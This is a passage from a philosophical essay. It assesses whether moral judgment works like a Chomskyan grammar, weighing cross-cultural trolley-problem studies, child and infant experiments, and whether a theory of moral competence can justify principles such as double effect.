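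In a study published in 2022, Bence Bago and many colleagues repeated Greene's experiments on personal force in 45 countries. In Western, Eastern and Southern countries, people objected more to harm when the agent's own muscles supplied the force. Greene had also found that personal force matters mainly when the harm is a means to the agent's goal. Bago's group found that pattern in Western countries, but elsewhere the result depended on which participants they excluded. So the effect of personal force looks widely shared, but its dependence on whether the harm is a means, which is the part that bears on Mikhail's rules about intentional battery, may not be.

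### Communities without trolleys

Hardly any of these participants lived by hunting or subsistence farming. Hauser's group and the anthropologist Frank Marlowe therefore rewrote the stories for the Hadza, a small group of hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. In one story, elephants are stampeding towards five people, and a man in a jeep can drive at the herd so that it turns and tramples one person instead. In another, someone can stop the herd by throwing a heavy person out of a tree. Hauser and colleagues report, without giving figures, that Marlowe's first results matched those from the website and that the Hadza also had trouble justifying their verdicts.

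In 2010, Linda Abarbanell and Hauser published a fuller study of a rural Mayan community in Mexico whose members speak Tseltal. Like the website visitors, the villagers judged a harm more severely when it was a means to a greater good than when it was a side effect, but they did not share the visitors' tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. Follow-up questions suggested that the villagers understood the stories and agreed that acting plays a larger part in causing harm than failing to act. A less rural group of Mayans with more schooling did judge acts more severely.

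This result fits the linguistic analogy rather well. In the 2006 experiment by Cushman and colleagues, people could usually explain why acting seemed worse than failing to act, but struggled to explain the difference between harm as a means and harm as a by-product. The villagers' judgments showed the second distinction but not the first. This is what we would expect if people learn some principles from their culture's talk about right and wrong and have others regardless of it. But the result comes from only one community, so it is weak evidence on its own.

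*Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that people in a horticultural population in Nicaragua were very willing to accept the sacrifice of one person for several. The account based on relational mobility would predict the opposite, because people in such communities mostly deal with neighbours and relatives they know well.

In 2016, Clark Barrett and colleagues tested whether people care if a wrong was intentional. They told stories about wrongs such as theft and poisoning to a few hundred people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale. People in every society gave some weight to intentions or mitigating circumstances, but the amount varied greatly. Intent mattered a lot in Los Angeles and hardly at all on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

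If those answers reveal people's competence, they are a serious problem for Mikhail. His model assigns intentions before it applies any rule, and both of his main rules depend on intentions, so a moral grammar without them would differ from the one he proposes.

However, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge by acts and outcomes alone in some contexts, so a society might simply do so more often. For example, a motorist who overstays at a parking meter gets the same fine whether she forgot or did it on purpose, but this doesn't show that traffic wardens lack the concept of intention.

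Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a case like this from Madagascar. People there expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related. They expect innocent people to suffer for it, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that people understood the role of intention, both for other wrongs and for incest itself, though an outsider might conclude otherwise. People were asking who was to blame, but also, more troublingly, what such acts would do to society. In the same way, someone who calls an accidental poisoning very bad may be thinking of the poisoned water, and a single rating won't show whether they are judging the harm or the person who caused it.

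### What a parameter would have to rule out

Hauser and colleagues respond to such findings with an idea from linguistics. English puts verbs before their objects, as in "eat rice", and prepositions before their nouns, as in "with chopsticks". Japanese reverses both orders. On a well-known account, a single setting, or parameter, fixes both, so a child who learns where the verb goes also learns something about prepositions. Hauser and colleagues think that each culture likewise creates its own exceptions to the shared moral principles by setting certain parameters.

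Their example is the killing of an unfaithful wife. They say that in several Arabic countries, custom expects the wife's own relatives to kill her to remove the family's shame. In the American South of the past, the husband was supposed to kill her to restore his honour. Both cultures forbade killing in general and made an exception for honour, but they differed on who was expected to do the killing.

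Carchidi (2019), in *The Nature of Morals*, holds that human biology sharply limits moral diversity. He thinks the intuitions underlying particular norms are innate, though the norms themselves are not, and that this helps explain how delegates from very different traditions could agree on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. But by his own account, the drafters set aside the foundations of human rights and hurried to finish before the Cold War made agreement impossible. They agreed on express principles, which diplomats can do without sharing operative ones.

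If a theorist can add a new parameter for every difference that an anthropologist finds, no such difference can refute the theory. Hauser and colleagues suggest a remedy in their discussion of language. They say that innate expectations make learning easier only because they restrict the range of possible languages, so no language can violate them. A moral grammarian should therefore be able to describe a moral system that no child could acquire, such as one in which harming people as a means is regularly better than harming them as a side effect. Finding a community that lived by that system would refute the theory.

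A second test follows from the Japanese example. One parameter should determine several features at once, so if the Tseltal village doesn't distinguish between acts and omissions, it should also differ in some other way that the theorist has predicted. Hauser and colleagues don't predict one, and they admit that nobody has catalogued the world's moral systems as linguists have catalogued its languages.

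A third test is when moral judgments become settled, because children set the parameters of their first language early and without effort. If people's judgments of omissions change when they go to school or move to town, those judgments are less like a first language. Such changes may explain why the two Mayan groups differ, but a comparison of different people at one time can't show whether anyone's judgments changed.

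Hauser and colleagues say that the analogy does not depend on parameters, because other versions of Chomsky's theory would work equally well. They also ask whether moral grammars might be mutually incomprehensible, as Chinese and Italian are. It seems clear that they are not. Most readers find the rule about the wife's relatives horrifying, but they can understand it at once and apply it to new cases.

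### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The main argument for innateness also comes from Chomsky. Children hear a limited number of sentences, many of them broken off or garbled, and nobody explains to them why "Joe's" sounds wrong at the end of a comparison. They get it right anyway, so Chomsky concluded that they must bring some knowledge of grammar with them. Dwyer and Mikhail argue similarly about morality. Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, sums up their argument as the claim that an innate programme best explains how quickly and easily children acquire a moral sense. In full, it needs several steps:

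1. Young children judge in accordance with a certain moral principle.
2. Their experience fits rival principles equally well, and nobody tells them which one is right.
3. If they relied only on general methods of learning, many of them would settle on a rival.
4. Hardly any of them do.
5. So they have an innate tendency to favour the principle they end up with.
6. This tendency is specific to morality.

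Dwyer's favourite example is the difference between moral rules and conventions. By the age of three or four, children usually say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with the teacher's permission. Parents forbid both, often in the same tone, and rarely explain that there are two kinds of rule. Mikhail adds that children of this age use intention to distinguish acts with the same result, and that slightly older children think punishment should be proportionate to the offence.

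There is fairly good evidence for the claim about intention. In the puppet-show experiments reported in *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, children tended to judge a character who meant well as nicer than one who meant harm, and to say that the one who meant harm deserved punishment, when they could not have concluded this from outcomes alone.

The contrast between moral rules and conventions is less secure, because adults do not always treat moral wrongs as independent of place and authority. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies condemned a wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities accepted it. If adults judge this way, children who say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher thinks have not yet acquired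 the adult competence. They may have overgeneralised a simple rule, as English-speaking children do when they say "goed".

Martin points out that the argument also depends on an earlier one, because innateness can explain how children acquire a moral grammar only if adults have one. He doubts that they do, partly because men and women judge some cases differently and because people favour their relatives, the young and members of their own group. If universal moral grammar cannot account for these patterns, he argues, then either it attributes the wrong rules to people or the mind does not use such a grammar. He notes that some other form of moral nativism could still be true.

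### Whether ordinary learning is enough

Jesse Prinz disputes the second step, arguing that children get a great deal of help. When a child hits someone, parents tend to punish him, show their anger, and point out that the victim is crying. When he eats with his fingers, they are more likely to talk about manners. A child who learns to feel differently about the two kinds of rule has learned the distinction. Prinz also denies that there are any universal moral rules to explain, since some societies have admired headhunters and others have gone to watch gladiators kill each other.

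The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that moral thinking develops reliably in almost all children and is probably an adaptation. But he thinks it develops reliably because adults organize children's learning. They tell stories, assign chores, supervise games and argue about other people's conduct in front of their children.

Ethics differs most from grammar in how much correction children receive. Parents seldom correct a toddler's syntax if they can tell what he wants, but they correct his behaviour constantly, so the moral stimulus is probably not as poor as the linguistic one. Prinz and Sterelny's case against innateness is less convincing for principles that parents themselves can't state, such as the distinction between means and by-product, because parents don't mention these principles when they correct a child.

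A child might still pick up such a principle from examples. Shaun Nichols and colleagues argued in 2016 that children could learn the difference between acting and allowing by ordinary statistical reasoning. Suppose a child hears of several violations of some rule and considers two hypotheses. The narrow rule forbids people to *do* a certain thing, and the broad rule also forbids them to *let* it happen. If a rule covers *k* kinds of violation, and the child hears examples chosen at random from them, then the probability of hearing any particular sequence of *n* examples is

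(1/*k*)ⁿ

Suppose a narrow rule covers ten kinds of violation, all of which involve doing something, and a broad rule covers those ten plus ten that involve letting something happen. If a child hears five examples and all involve doing something, they are 32 (2⁵) times more probable under the narrow rule. The broad rule also fits every example, but if it were the real rule, it would be a strange coincidence that none involved letting something happen. Even a child who initially thought the broad rule ten times more likely should now favor the narrow one by about three to one.

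Nichols's group found that adults who learned invented rules from examples generalised in roughly this way. The group also searched transcripts of parents talking to small children and found that the parents almost always objected to what people had done and hardly ever to what they had allowed. So children seem to get the evidence this kind of learner needs. Learning of this kind might also explain the findings from the Tseltal village, if people there more often blame each other for failing to help, though nobody has checked this.

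The learner in this example already has the concepts of doing and letting, and considers only two rules. A defender of innateness will ask why children consider these rules and not others that fit the examples just as well, such as a rule that forbids the action only on weekdays. That is a fair question, but the answer need not involve anything moral. A child may prefer simple rules about actions because she prefers simple rules in general.

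Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model of moral learning in 2017. The learner in the model watches a few people make choices that affect others and infers how much weight each of them gives to other people's welfare. It also looks for a general pattern behind these weights, such as a tendency to favour relatives, and adjusts its own values towards those of people it cares about. It can then judge cases involving people it has never met. Hume and Rawls argued that an unlimited range of moral judgments requires general principles. The learner acquires such principles from sparse and noisy evidence, so the model accounts for that range without making the principles innate.

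The model's learner starts with the ability to represent one person as caring about how another fares, and with a tendency to bring its values into line with those of others. People may well be born with both, but both are also useful for friendship, trade and gossip. The dispute has therefore largely moved to the sixth step. Almost everyone involved accepts that children are born with some relevant abilities, but they disagree about whether any of these are specifically moral.

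### What preschoolers do with harm as a means

If the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a by-product is innate, it might appear early in childhood. In *Early ethics*, Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) tested 75 children aged three to six and their mothers at a children's hospital in Mexico City. They replaced the trolley with a ball about to hit five children, so that the worst outcome was an injury, and asked whether the character should act.

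| Way of protecting the five | Mothers | All children | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the ball towards one child | 83% | 65% | 53% | 73% |
| Drop a child into its path through a hatch | 60% | 55% | 47% | 60% |
| Push a child off a bridge into its path | 23% | 45% | 37% | 51% |

Comparing the top two rows tests for the difference between means and by-product, and comparing the lower two tests for physical contact. The researchers conclude that the mothers followed both distinctions and that the children followed neither. (Some of the printed test statistics don't match their p-values, so the percentages are a better guide.)

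The children's answers fall in the same order as their mothers', but by ten points each time, compared with 23 and 37 for the mothers. With only 75 children, a ten-point drop could easily be chance. Apart from the first story, the children were also close to an even split, as they would be if many were guessing. The check questions asked only whether the characters could see the ball, so they did not establish that a four-year-old in a hospital waiting room had understood how a child with a backpack would stop it. Sydney Levine and Alan Leslie reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, reporting that preschoolers do use the distinction between means and by-product.

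The Mexican study was modelled on one that Niklas Dworazik and colleagues published in 2019. In the 2019 study, the 56 pairs of mothers and children gave the same answer 71% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance. In Mexico, mothers and children did not agree significantly on any single story. Even clear agreement would not show that children learn their verdicts at home, because they also share their mothers' genes.

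If small children really lack the distinction, the first step of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus is in doubt, at least for this principle. The argument relies on children acquiring the principle quickly, and someone who acquires it at twelve has had many more years in which to learn it. Late acquisition would not refute innateness, since adult teeth also come in late without being learned.

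### Infants and helpers

Infants have had much less time to learn than older children and adults. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants one character helping a climber up a hill and another pushing it down. Most infants then reached for the helper, which many writers took as a sign that moral evaluation begins before speech.

Attempts to replicate the finding that infants prefer helpers have mostly failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated films and had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. A coordinated replication, published as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), tested hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories and found no preference for the character who helped another up a hill. The researchers conclude that the effect is weaker than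 previously thought, develops later, or does not exist.

Hamlin's group has since had more success with a different story. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 infants puppet shows over video calls in which a bear drops its ball, and one rabbit rolls it back while another runs off with it. Afterwards, 22 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for about ten seconds on average compared with six and a half for the other. The evidence for this preference was weaker when one rabbit acted inconsistently. When it behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, only one of three analyses showed that infants preferred the more helpful rabbit. When the odd act came first, the infants showed no sign of a preference.

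Woo and colleagues note that a meta-analysis that includes the failures still favours a preference for helpers. That may be right, but a meta-analysis depends on the quality of the published studies it combines, and a coordinated replication with a fixed plan deserves more weight on the hill experiment itself. It seems safe to say only that some infants prefer helpers in some set-ups.

It is also unclear how much this preference has to do with moral judgment. In the preschool experiments, three- and four-year-olds relied less on intentions when saying which puppet they *liked* than when saying which was nicer or should be punished. If liking and judging already differ at that age, an infant's longer look may be an early form of liking. Studies of the infants' preference also don't bear on double effect or battery, the principles Mikhail thinks are part of the grammar.

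### Whose competence the verdicts describe

The surveys support the claim that people rank the killings in a few artificial scenarios similarly, but people differ widely in how willing they are to accept those killings and in how much they care about omissions and intentions. The evidence for an innate and specifically moral grammar is weaker. Researchers using intuitions as data therefore can't assume that all respondents' answers reflect the same system.

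According to the 2008 chapter by Hauser and colleagues, 72% of the people in the web experiment approved of Oscar's act and 55% approved of Ned's. That 17-point gap could arise because everyone is slightly more reluctant to use a man as a means, or because about one person in six draws a sharp line between the two cases and everyone else draws none. The averages fit both explanations, which would be very different findings about moral competence. To tell them apart, a researcher needs many verdicts from each person, as a linguist collects hundreds of judgments from one speaker before describing her dialect.

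If everyone had the same moral competence, different people's verdicts would be repeated measurements of one thing, and a theorist could treat a dissenting minority as noise. Rawls's 1951 requirement that competent judges agree makes some sense on that assumption. If competences differ, the dissenters' verdicts may accurately reflect a different moral grammar. A person's verdict is then evidence about that person's own competence, and about someone else's only so far as there is independent reason to think the two are alike.

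Rawls had given up the demand for agreement by 1971, when he counted only his own views and the reader's. He explained that nobody could know whether or how people's conceptions of justice vary without a better account of their structure, which was lacking even for one person. He thought describing one educated person's sense of justice would be a good start, as describing one speaker's sense of grammar reveals a lot about language. He said that if people's conceptions turned out to differ, how they differ would be a matter of first importance.

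This is a sensible order of work for describing a mental system, because comparing two systems requires a description of each, but it is risky to generalise from the first one. A linguist who had studied only English might suppose that verbs come before their objects in every language. Similarly, a philosopher who consulted only himself and his readers might suppose that everyone thinks it worse to harm people than to let them come to harm. He could not have learned about the Tseltal village from his own considered judgments.

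## Whether a theory of moral competence can justify moral principles

Suppose the survey results had been much more consistent than they were, and researchers who questioned people in every country, many times each, had found that the principle of double effect operates in everyone's moral judgments. Everyone who thought calmly about Ned would therefore condemn him for using the man on the loop to slow the trolley.

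A utilitarian could accept all of this and still say that Ned ought to save the five. She would share everyone else's competence and reluctance but think the rule behind that reluctance is mistaken. Her position is consistent, so anyone who argues from what people judge to what is right has to say where she goes wrong.

### The missing premise

The argument against her runs as follows:

1. People make certain considered judgments, for example that Oscar may throw the switch and Ned may not.
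2. A moral competence that contains principle P explains these judgments better than any rival account does.
3. So P is operative in these people.
4. So P is correct.

Most of the disputes about trolley experiments and formal models concern line 2. Line 3 can be inferred from lines 1 and 2 in the way a doctor infers an infection from symptoms. Line 4 does not follow from the first three lines, which are not about correctness and could all be true of a gangster and his I-morality. The argument needs a further premise that the principles operative in people, or in some special group of people, are correct or at least probably correct.

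Reasoning about chance shows how such a premise can fail. Many people who see a roulette wheel land on red five times expect black next. Suppose they expect this calmly, stand by it on reflection, and do so because they tacitly follow a rule that runs tend to even out. The rule is then operative in their reasoning even though it is false. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett used this fallacy to argue against the idea that rules and particular inferences justify each other by mutual adjustment, which Rawls credited to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. L. Jonathan Cohen replied in 1981 with an analogy to linguistics. He held that ordinary people's intuitions set the standard for good reasoning, so their competence cannot be at fault and their errors must be errors of performance. His view is hard to believe about roulette, because anyone can check the rule by spinning the wheel a few thousand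 times.

No experiment can test whether the principle of double effect is true. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral judgments differ from scientific observations in a related way. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the best explanation of her thought includes a real proton. When Anna hears what the neighbour's son did to the cat and judges that he acted wrongly, the story and her moral sensibility seem to explain her judgment completely, whether or not the act really was wrong. If Harman is right, a better theory of moral competence makes moral principles harder to justify. Mikhail's six steps, if they worked perfectly, would explain everyone's verdict on Ned without assuming that the verdict is true.

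Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that wrongness does appear in ordinary explanations. In his view, the boy's act was wrong because it was cruel, and Anna would not have condemned it if it had not been wrong. This persuades anyone who already accepts that cruelty makes acts wrong, but that is a moral premise, which a theory of Anna's mind does not contain.

### Hare and Singer's objections, and Mikhail's replies

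R. M. Hare, an English utilitarian who reviewed *A Theory of Justice* in 1973, thought that Rawls had ignored this gap. He agreed that linguists may test a grammar against what people say when they speak carefully, because careful speakers have the last word on what is correct in their language, but he denied that they have the last word on what is right. According to Hare, people's actual judgments can test only anthropological theories about what people think one ought to do. He accused Rawls of an old-fashioned subjectivism, on which whether Rawls is right depends on whether his reader agrees with him. Thomas Nagel, who was more sympathetic to the book, wrote that year that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but that an act ordinary people agree in condemning may not be wrong.

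In 1974, Peter Singer went further and suggested that our particular moral judgments may come from discarded religions, warped views about sex, or customs that helped some group survive in conditions that disappeared long ago. If so, he thought, we would do better to forget them and start again from moral axioms as close to self-evident as we can find.

Mikhail gives three replies in *Elements of Moral Cognition*. One is that Rawls separated the empirical question from the normative one. In section 9 of his book, Rawls asks which principles describe people's sense of justice. Whether anyone is justified in accepting those principles is a different question, which Mikhail calls the question of normative adequacy. On this reading, Hare objects to an inference that Rawls did not make. The reply defends Rawls well, and Mikhail even better, but it grants Hare's main point that fitting people's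 judgments does not by itself make a principle correct.

Mikhail also replies that his critics take a theory of learning for granted. Hare and Singer write as if moral judgments came from upbringing, religion and custom, but whether they do is one of the questions a theory of moral competence should answer. Singer's suggestion does look doubtful for double effect, since Hauser's group found that people with no religion, like Protestants, judged Ned's and Oscar's cases differently. But people without a religion may still learn moral habits from religious grandparents, and the evidence that moral principles are innate is weak.

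If better evidence showed that double effect is innate, it could not be a relic of a discarded religion, but Singer would have another argument against it. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he explains people's reluctance to push the man off the footbridge as an evolved reaction to violence at close quarters, the only kind our distant ancestors could commit. He sees no moral significance in whether a killer uses a method that was available a million years ago. This explanation fits Frank far better than Ned, who throws a switch. Even so, it shows that a nativist answer to Singer only replaces one questionable origin with another.

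The third reply concerns what the data are. Hare speaks of testing theories against what people say, but linguists study what speakers "cognize", Chomsky's word for knowing something, not necessarily consciously. Moral theorists who follow them study what people cognize about morality, and an opinion poll would be a poor substitute for that. Mikhail is right to correct Hare here, and the correction shows why "anthropological" is the wrong word for a theory of a mental system. But the correction does not help with line 4, because a person can cognize a mistaken principle just as easily as she can state one.

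### What Rawls meant by "a kind of psychology"

Rawls accepted much of this himself. *The Independence of Moral Theory* (Rawls 1975) uses "moral theory" to mean the study of the moral conceptions that people hold or might hold, such as utilitarianism or his own view of justice. This is one part of moral philosophy, which also includes questions such as what moral words mean and whether there are moral truths. Rawls proposed to set the problem of moral truth aside until philosophers better understood the structure of moral conceptions. He said the search for reflective equilibrium could be called "a kind of psychology" and does not presuppose that objective moral truths exist. He added that people might still hold contrary moral conceptions even if everyone reached wide reflective equilibrium.

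So moral theory in this sense is largely descriptive psychology, as Hare charged, but Rawls was not embarrassed by this. Jezzi (2016), in *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*, traces the project to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whose *The Methods of Ethics* Rawls regarded as the outstanding achievement in modern moral theory. Sidgwick compared several ways of deciding what to do, and Rawls wanted to compare a wider range in more detail.

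But Rawls didn't regard this kind of psychology as the whole of ethics. A person who holds a moral conception uses it to decide what to do and may regard it as the truth about right and wrong. A theorist can describe that person without establishing whether she is entitled to regard her conception as true. Several philosophers have offered premises that would settle this question, and each reaches a different answer about Ned.

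### A presumption for principles that fit

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls set out to show that his decision procedure is reasonable, which already goes beyond psychology. His earliest premise was a presumption that principles which explicate the considered judgments of competent judges are likely to be reasonable, given how he had selected both the judges and the judgments.

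Opponents can overturn a presumption, and Rawls wanted more evidence before calling a principle justified. Competent judges should accept the principle after free discussion. It should resolve new and disputed cases in a way nearly all of them find acceptable. It should also sometimes prevail over a judgment that conflicts with it, as the rule about unchosen characteristics might prevail over Clara's blame of Tom.

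If double effect operated in everyone, the presumption would almost certainly be in its favor. It is less certain to pass the other tests. In the 2006 experiment by Cushman and colleagues, some people whose ratings had followed the principle then denied that it marked any moral difference. Nobody had presented the principle to them or argued for it, so they were not rejecting it after free discussion. Still, their answers suggest that a principle can shape many verdicts but win fewer supporters once people compare the cases.

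Rawls's presumption also makes the psychology less important than it first seems. A principle can explicate people's judgments without being at work in their minds. If Nichols's two separate systems together produced the verdicts, double effect would not be operative, but it would have the same claim to be reasonable. Rawls's 1951 argument goes from line 1 to a weakened line 4 without relying on line 3.

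O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends Rawls against Hare and Singer by arguing that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges agree on, not on intuitions as such. He also argues that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that everyone has to appeal to a moral consensus at some point.

The last claim is plausible, since even Singer's axioms must seem true to someone. But agreement is good evidence that a judgment is right only when people reach it more or less independently. If one factory set two hundred clocks ten minutes fast, they would all show the same time, so checking a second clock would add nothing to checking the first. Universal moral grammar implies that people agree partly because they all start with the same innate principles. If it is true, worldwide agreement about Ned is excellent evidence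 that people share a moral competence, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence that their verdict is right.

### What people would choose without knowing who they are

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls added the requirement that principles should not only match considered judgments but also be the ones that rational people would choose in the original position, where nobody knows which place in society they will occupy. He described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice, which seems to offer what line 4 lacks, a reason to accept a principle other than the fact that people already follow it.

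An impartial point of view can be used to explain moral judgments or to justify moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Hume thought people judge morally by setting aside their own interests in imagination and considering an act's effects on everyone, and that he used this to account for their agreement. Later philosophers used such points of view mainly to assess and justify principles. The claim that people *do* judge as if from behind a veil of ignorance is psychological, and experiments might refute it, whereas the claim that principles chosen there are justified is normative.

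Rawls designed the original position for choosing the basic institutions of a society, but he also extended it to principles for individuals, so one can apply it to the trolley problem. Six people are on the tracks, five on the main line and one on Ned's loop. If you are equally likely to be any of them, your chance of dying is five in six if everyone obeys the principle of double effect, and one in six if Ned may throw the switch, so a rational person would reject double effect. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported that people were more willing to approve of pushing the man in a footbridge story after considering what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it.

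Rawls would not have allowed the calculation, because people in his original position have no basis for assigning probabilities and pay most attention to the worst possible outcome. Here the worst outcome is death under either rule, so this doesn't help them choose. They also have to choose general rules that everyone will know about and live with. A rule that lets people kill one person whenever it saves several would allow a surgeon to take a healthy patient's organs to save five others, and most people would be afraid to go into hospital. A group worried about that might settle on something like the principle of double effect. They would choose it for the security it offers, whether or not anyone had it in his head beforehand.

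Which principles are chosen therefore depends heavily on how one describes the choice, and Rawls adjusts that description partly by checking whether the chosen principles match considered judgments. This need not be viciously circular, because he also gives independent reasons for some features of the original position, for example that nobody should be able to tailor principles to his own advantage. But if a theorist kept changing the description until it led to the principle of double effect, the choice would give that principle no support beyond the judgments that guided the changes.

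In lectures published in 1980, Rawls described a view he called Kantian constructivism, on which there are no moral facts apart from the procedure for constructing the principles. He said it is better to call the principles "most reasonable for us" than to call them true. Jezzi argues that the lectures nevertheless make most sense if moral truth consists in matching facts that the procedure determines, and notes that Rawls was explaining this view without claiming to defend it. On either reading, the missing premise is that the correct principles are those that free and equal people would agree to. Psychology can still help determine whether people could live by a principle, but finding that everyone already follows double effect would not show that they would agree to it as free and equal people.

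### Whether the capacity is reliable

Perhaps moral competence is good at detecting right and wrong, as eyesight is good at detecting edges and as Prevett thought linguistic competence might be at detecting grammatical sentences. If so, discovering that the principle of double effect operates in everyone would give us fairly strong grounds for believing the principle.

It is hard to show that the premise is true. Cummins compares the problem to the one Galileo faced when he first used the telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, sceptics could ask whether the instrument had produced them, and he could answer by pointing it at distant objects on earth and then walking over to look. A theorist who wants to calibrate moral intuitions in this way needs some other access to moral truth, and Cummins concludes that anybody who has that access no longer needs the intuitions.

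He may be asking too much. We can't check our senses without using any of them either, and we trust them partly because sight and touch usually agree. Moral judgments can support each other similarly, for example when a principle drawn from cases about lying also gives acceptable results in cases about theft. But gamblers' expectations about roulette, coins and dice would support each other too, since they all come from the same false rule.

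How people came by their moral competence could count for or against its reliability. If the double-effect pattern is an accident of how the mind is built, as most of the theories that Cushman reviewed imply, it would be remarkable luck if it matched a moral truth. An adaptive explanation might give more reason to trust the pattern. People who are willing to use others as tools are dangerous to live with, so a tendency to condemn them could have helped groups to cooperate. Someone who thinks that morality is, at bottom, a set of terms for cooperating would see that history as some reason to trust the capacity. People who reject that view of morality would not, and biology cannot settle the disagreement.

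### Correct for those who hold it

Harman avoids the problem by changing what "correct" means. In *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), a debate with Judith Jarvis Thomson, he compares wrongness to motion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the fields, and there is no further fact about whether she is *really* moving. Likewise, an act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, and no framework is the true one. The analogy with linguistics suits this view well, since linguists do not ask which variety of English is correct in itself. If a person's moral framework is the I-morality that produces her judgments, the gap between lines 3 and 4 almost disappears, because any principle operative in her is correct for her.

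If the principle of double effect operated in everyone, a relativist would conclude that Ned acts wrongly relative to every human moral framework. In practice this would look like a universal moral truth, but it would depend on our having the principle. Intelligent creatures whose moral competence lacked it could approve of what Ned does without being mistaken, and so could our descendants if they lost it.

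What Harman should say to a utilitarian who has the principle in her competence but rejects it on reflection depends on what her moral framework is. If it is the unconscious system, she is wrong by her own standards without knowing it. If it consists of the values she endorses, she is right, and the psychologist has not discovered her framework. In work from the 1970s, Harman based morality on implicit agreements between people, which fits the endorsed values better. He thought, for example, that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to help because rich and poor both gain from a rule against harm, while a strong duty to help would burden the rich more than it benefited them. The resulting principle is a product of bargaining between people, and a theory of one person's unconscious rules would at best show the effects of that bargaining.

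Most people would also find it hard to accept what this premise implies about the man who thinks calmly that his daughters' education matters less than his sons'. If a principle that gives girls' interests half weight guides his judgments, and nothing else he accepts conflicts with it, then the principle is correct relative to his framework. Harman can add that it is wrong relative to our framework and that we may oppose the man, but he can't say that the man has overlooked something.

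### Convictions as the data of ethics

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the intuitionist W. D. Ross wrote that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics "just as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science". He held that people know several basic duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others. He called these prima facie duties, which always count for or against an act but can be outweighed by other duties. In his view, people come to know them by noticing that a feature counts the same way in one case after another, until they see that it must always do so. Ross called this process intuitive induction and compared the resulting truths to the axioms of geometry.

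Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, argues that intuitionists need an accurate account of what mature people believe, since a theory built on convictions that nobody holds would be empty. They also need a separate defence of the claim that these convictions deserve trust. An intuitionist who has both can learn the content of morality partly by finding out what people think, without assuming that a psychological fact entails a moral one. Schwind treats the second task as unfinished but thinks some recent proposals are promising. These include the views that whoever properly understands a self-evident proposition is thereby justified in believing it, that some moral statements are true by virtue of their concepts, and that a proposition's seeming true is itself a reason to believe it.

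For the first task, he compares Ross's list of duties with Mikhail's rules.

| Ross | Mikhail |
|---|---|
| Not harming others | The ban on intentional battery and homicide |
| Justice | The equal worth of every person's life |
| Helping others | The Rescue Principle |
| Keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, self-improvement | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | Double effect, self-preservation, a ranking of harms by gravity and risk |

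Schwind attributes most of the mismatch to the different cases each man studied. Trolley cases don't involve promises, and Ross was mainly looking for counterexamples to the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. This explanation is fair, but it also means that nobody has compared the two lists on the same judgments, so their partial overlap is modest support for either.

Double effect is a poor candidate for the kind of self-evident truth Ross described. Such a truth need not be obvious to everyone, but a person has to understand it before she can see that it is true, and many people who follow double effect can't state it. Schwind answers that careful people can work out the principles they follow, as Thomas Aquinas did when he arrived at a form of double effect by thinking about killing in self-defence. That may be right, but then the support for the principle comes from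 Aquinas's reflection, and finding that people who have never reflected on it also follow it adds little.

There is also a dispute about what sort of rules underlie moral judgment. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman gave Mikhail a case in which killing one person is the only way to save a very large number. Many people would permit the killing, but Mikhail's rules forbid it because it is a means to saving the others. Mikhail replied that one can always add an exception to the rule. Schwind objects that every conflict between duties would then need its own exception. He thinks Mikhail cannot keep all three of his commitments: that verdicts follow deductively from rules, that the rules explain every moral judgment, and that a finite brain can store them. Schwind would drop the first and let people weigh competing considerations by judgment where no rule fixes their weights.

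This objection is too quick, because a finite rule can cover endless cases if it contains quantities, as the rule for a taxi fare does. The model that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published in 2015 already combines intentions with the number of lives at stake. Weighing may therefore be regular without being a list of exceptions. But Schwind is probably right that using a person as a means often counts against an act without settling whether the act is wrong. An intuitionist who accepted his version, and had somehow completed the defence of our convictions, would conclude that Ned has a real moral reason to leave the switch alone, but would still not know whether that reason outweighs five lives.

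### Describing a conception or deciding what to believe

T. M. Scanlon distinguished two readings of reflective equilibrium in *Rawls on Justification* (2003). On the descriptive reading, it is a way to find out what conception of justice a person or group holds. On the deliberative reading, it is a way to work out what to believe about justice. Scanlon thinks the deliberative reading matters more for justification.

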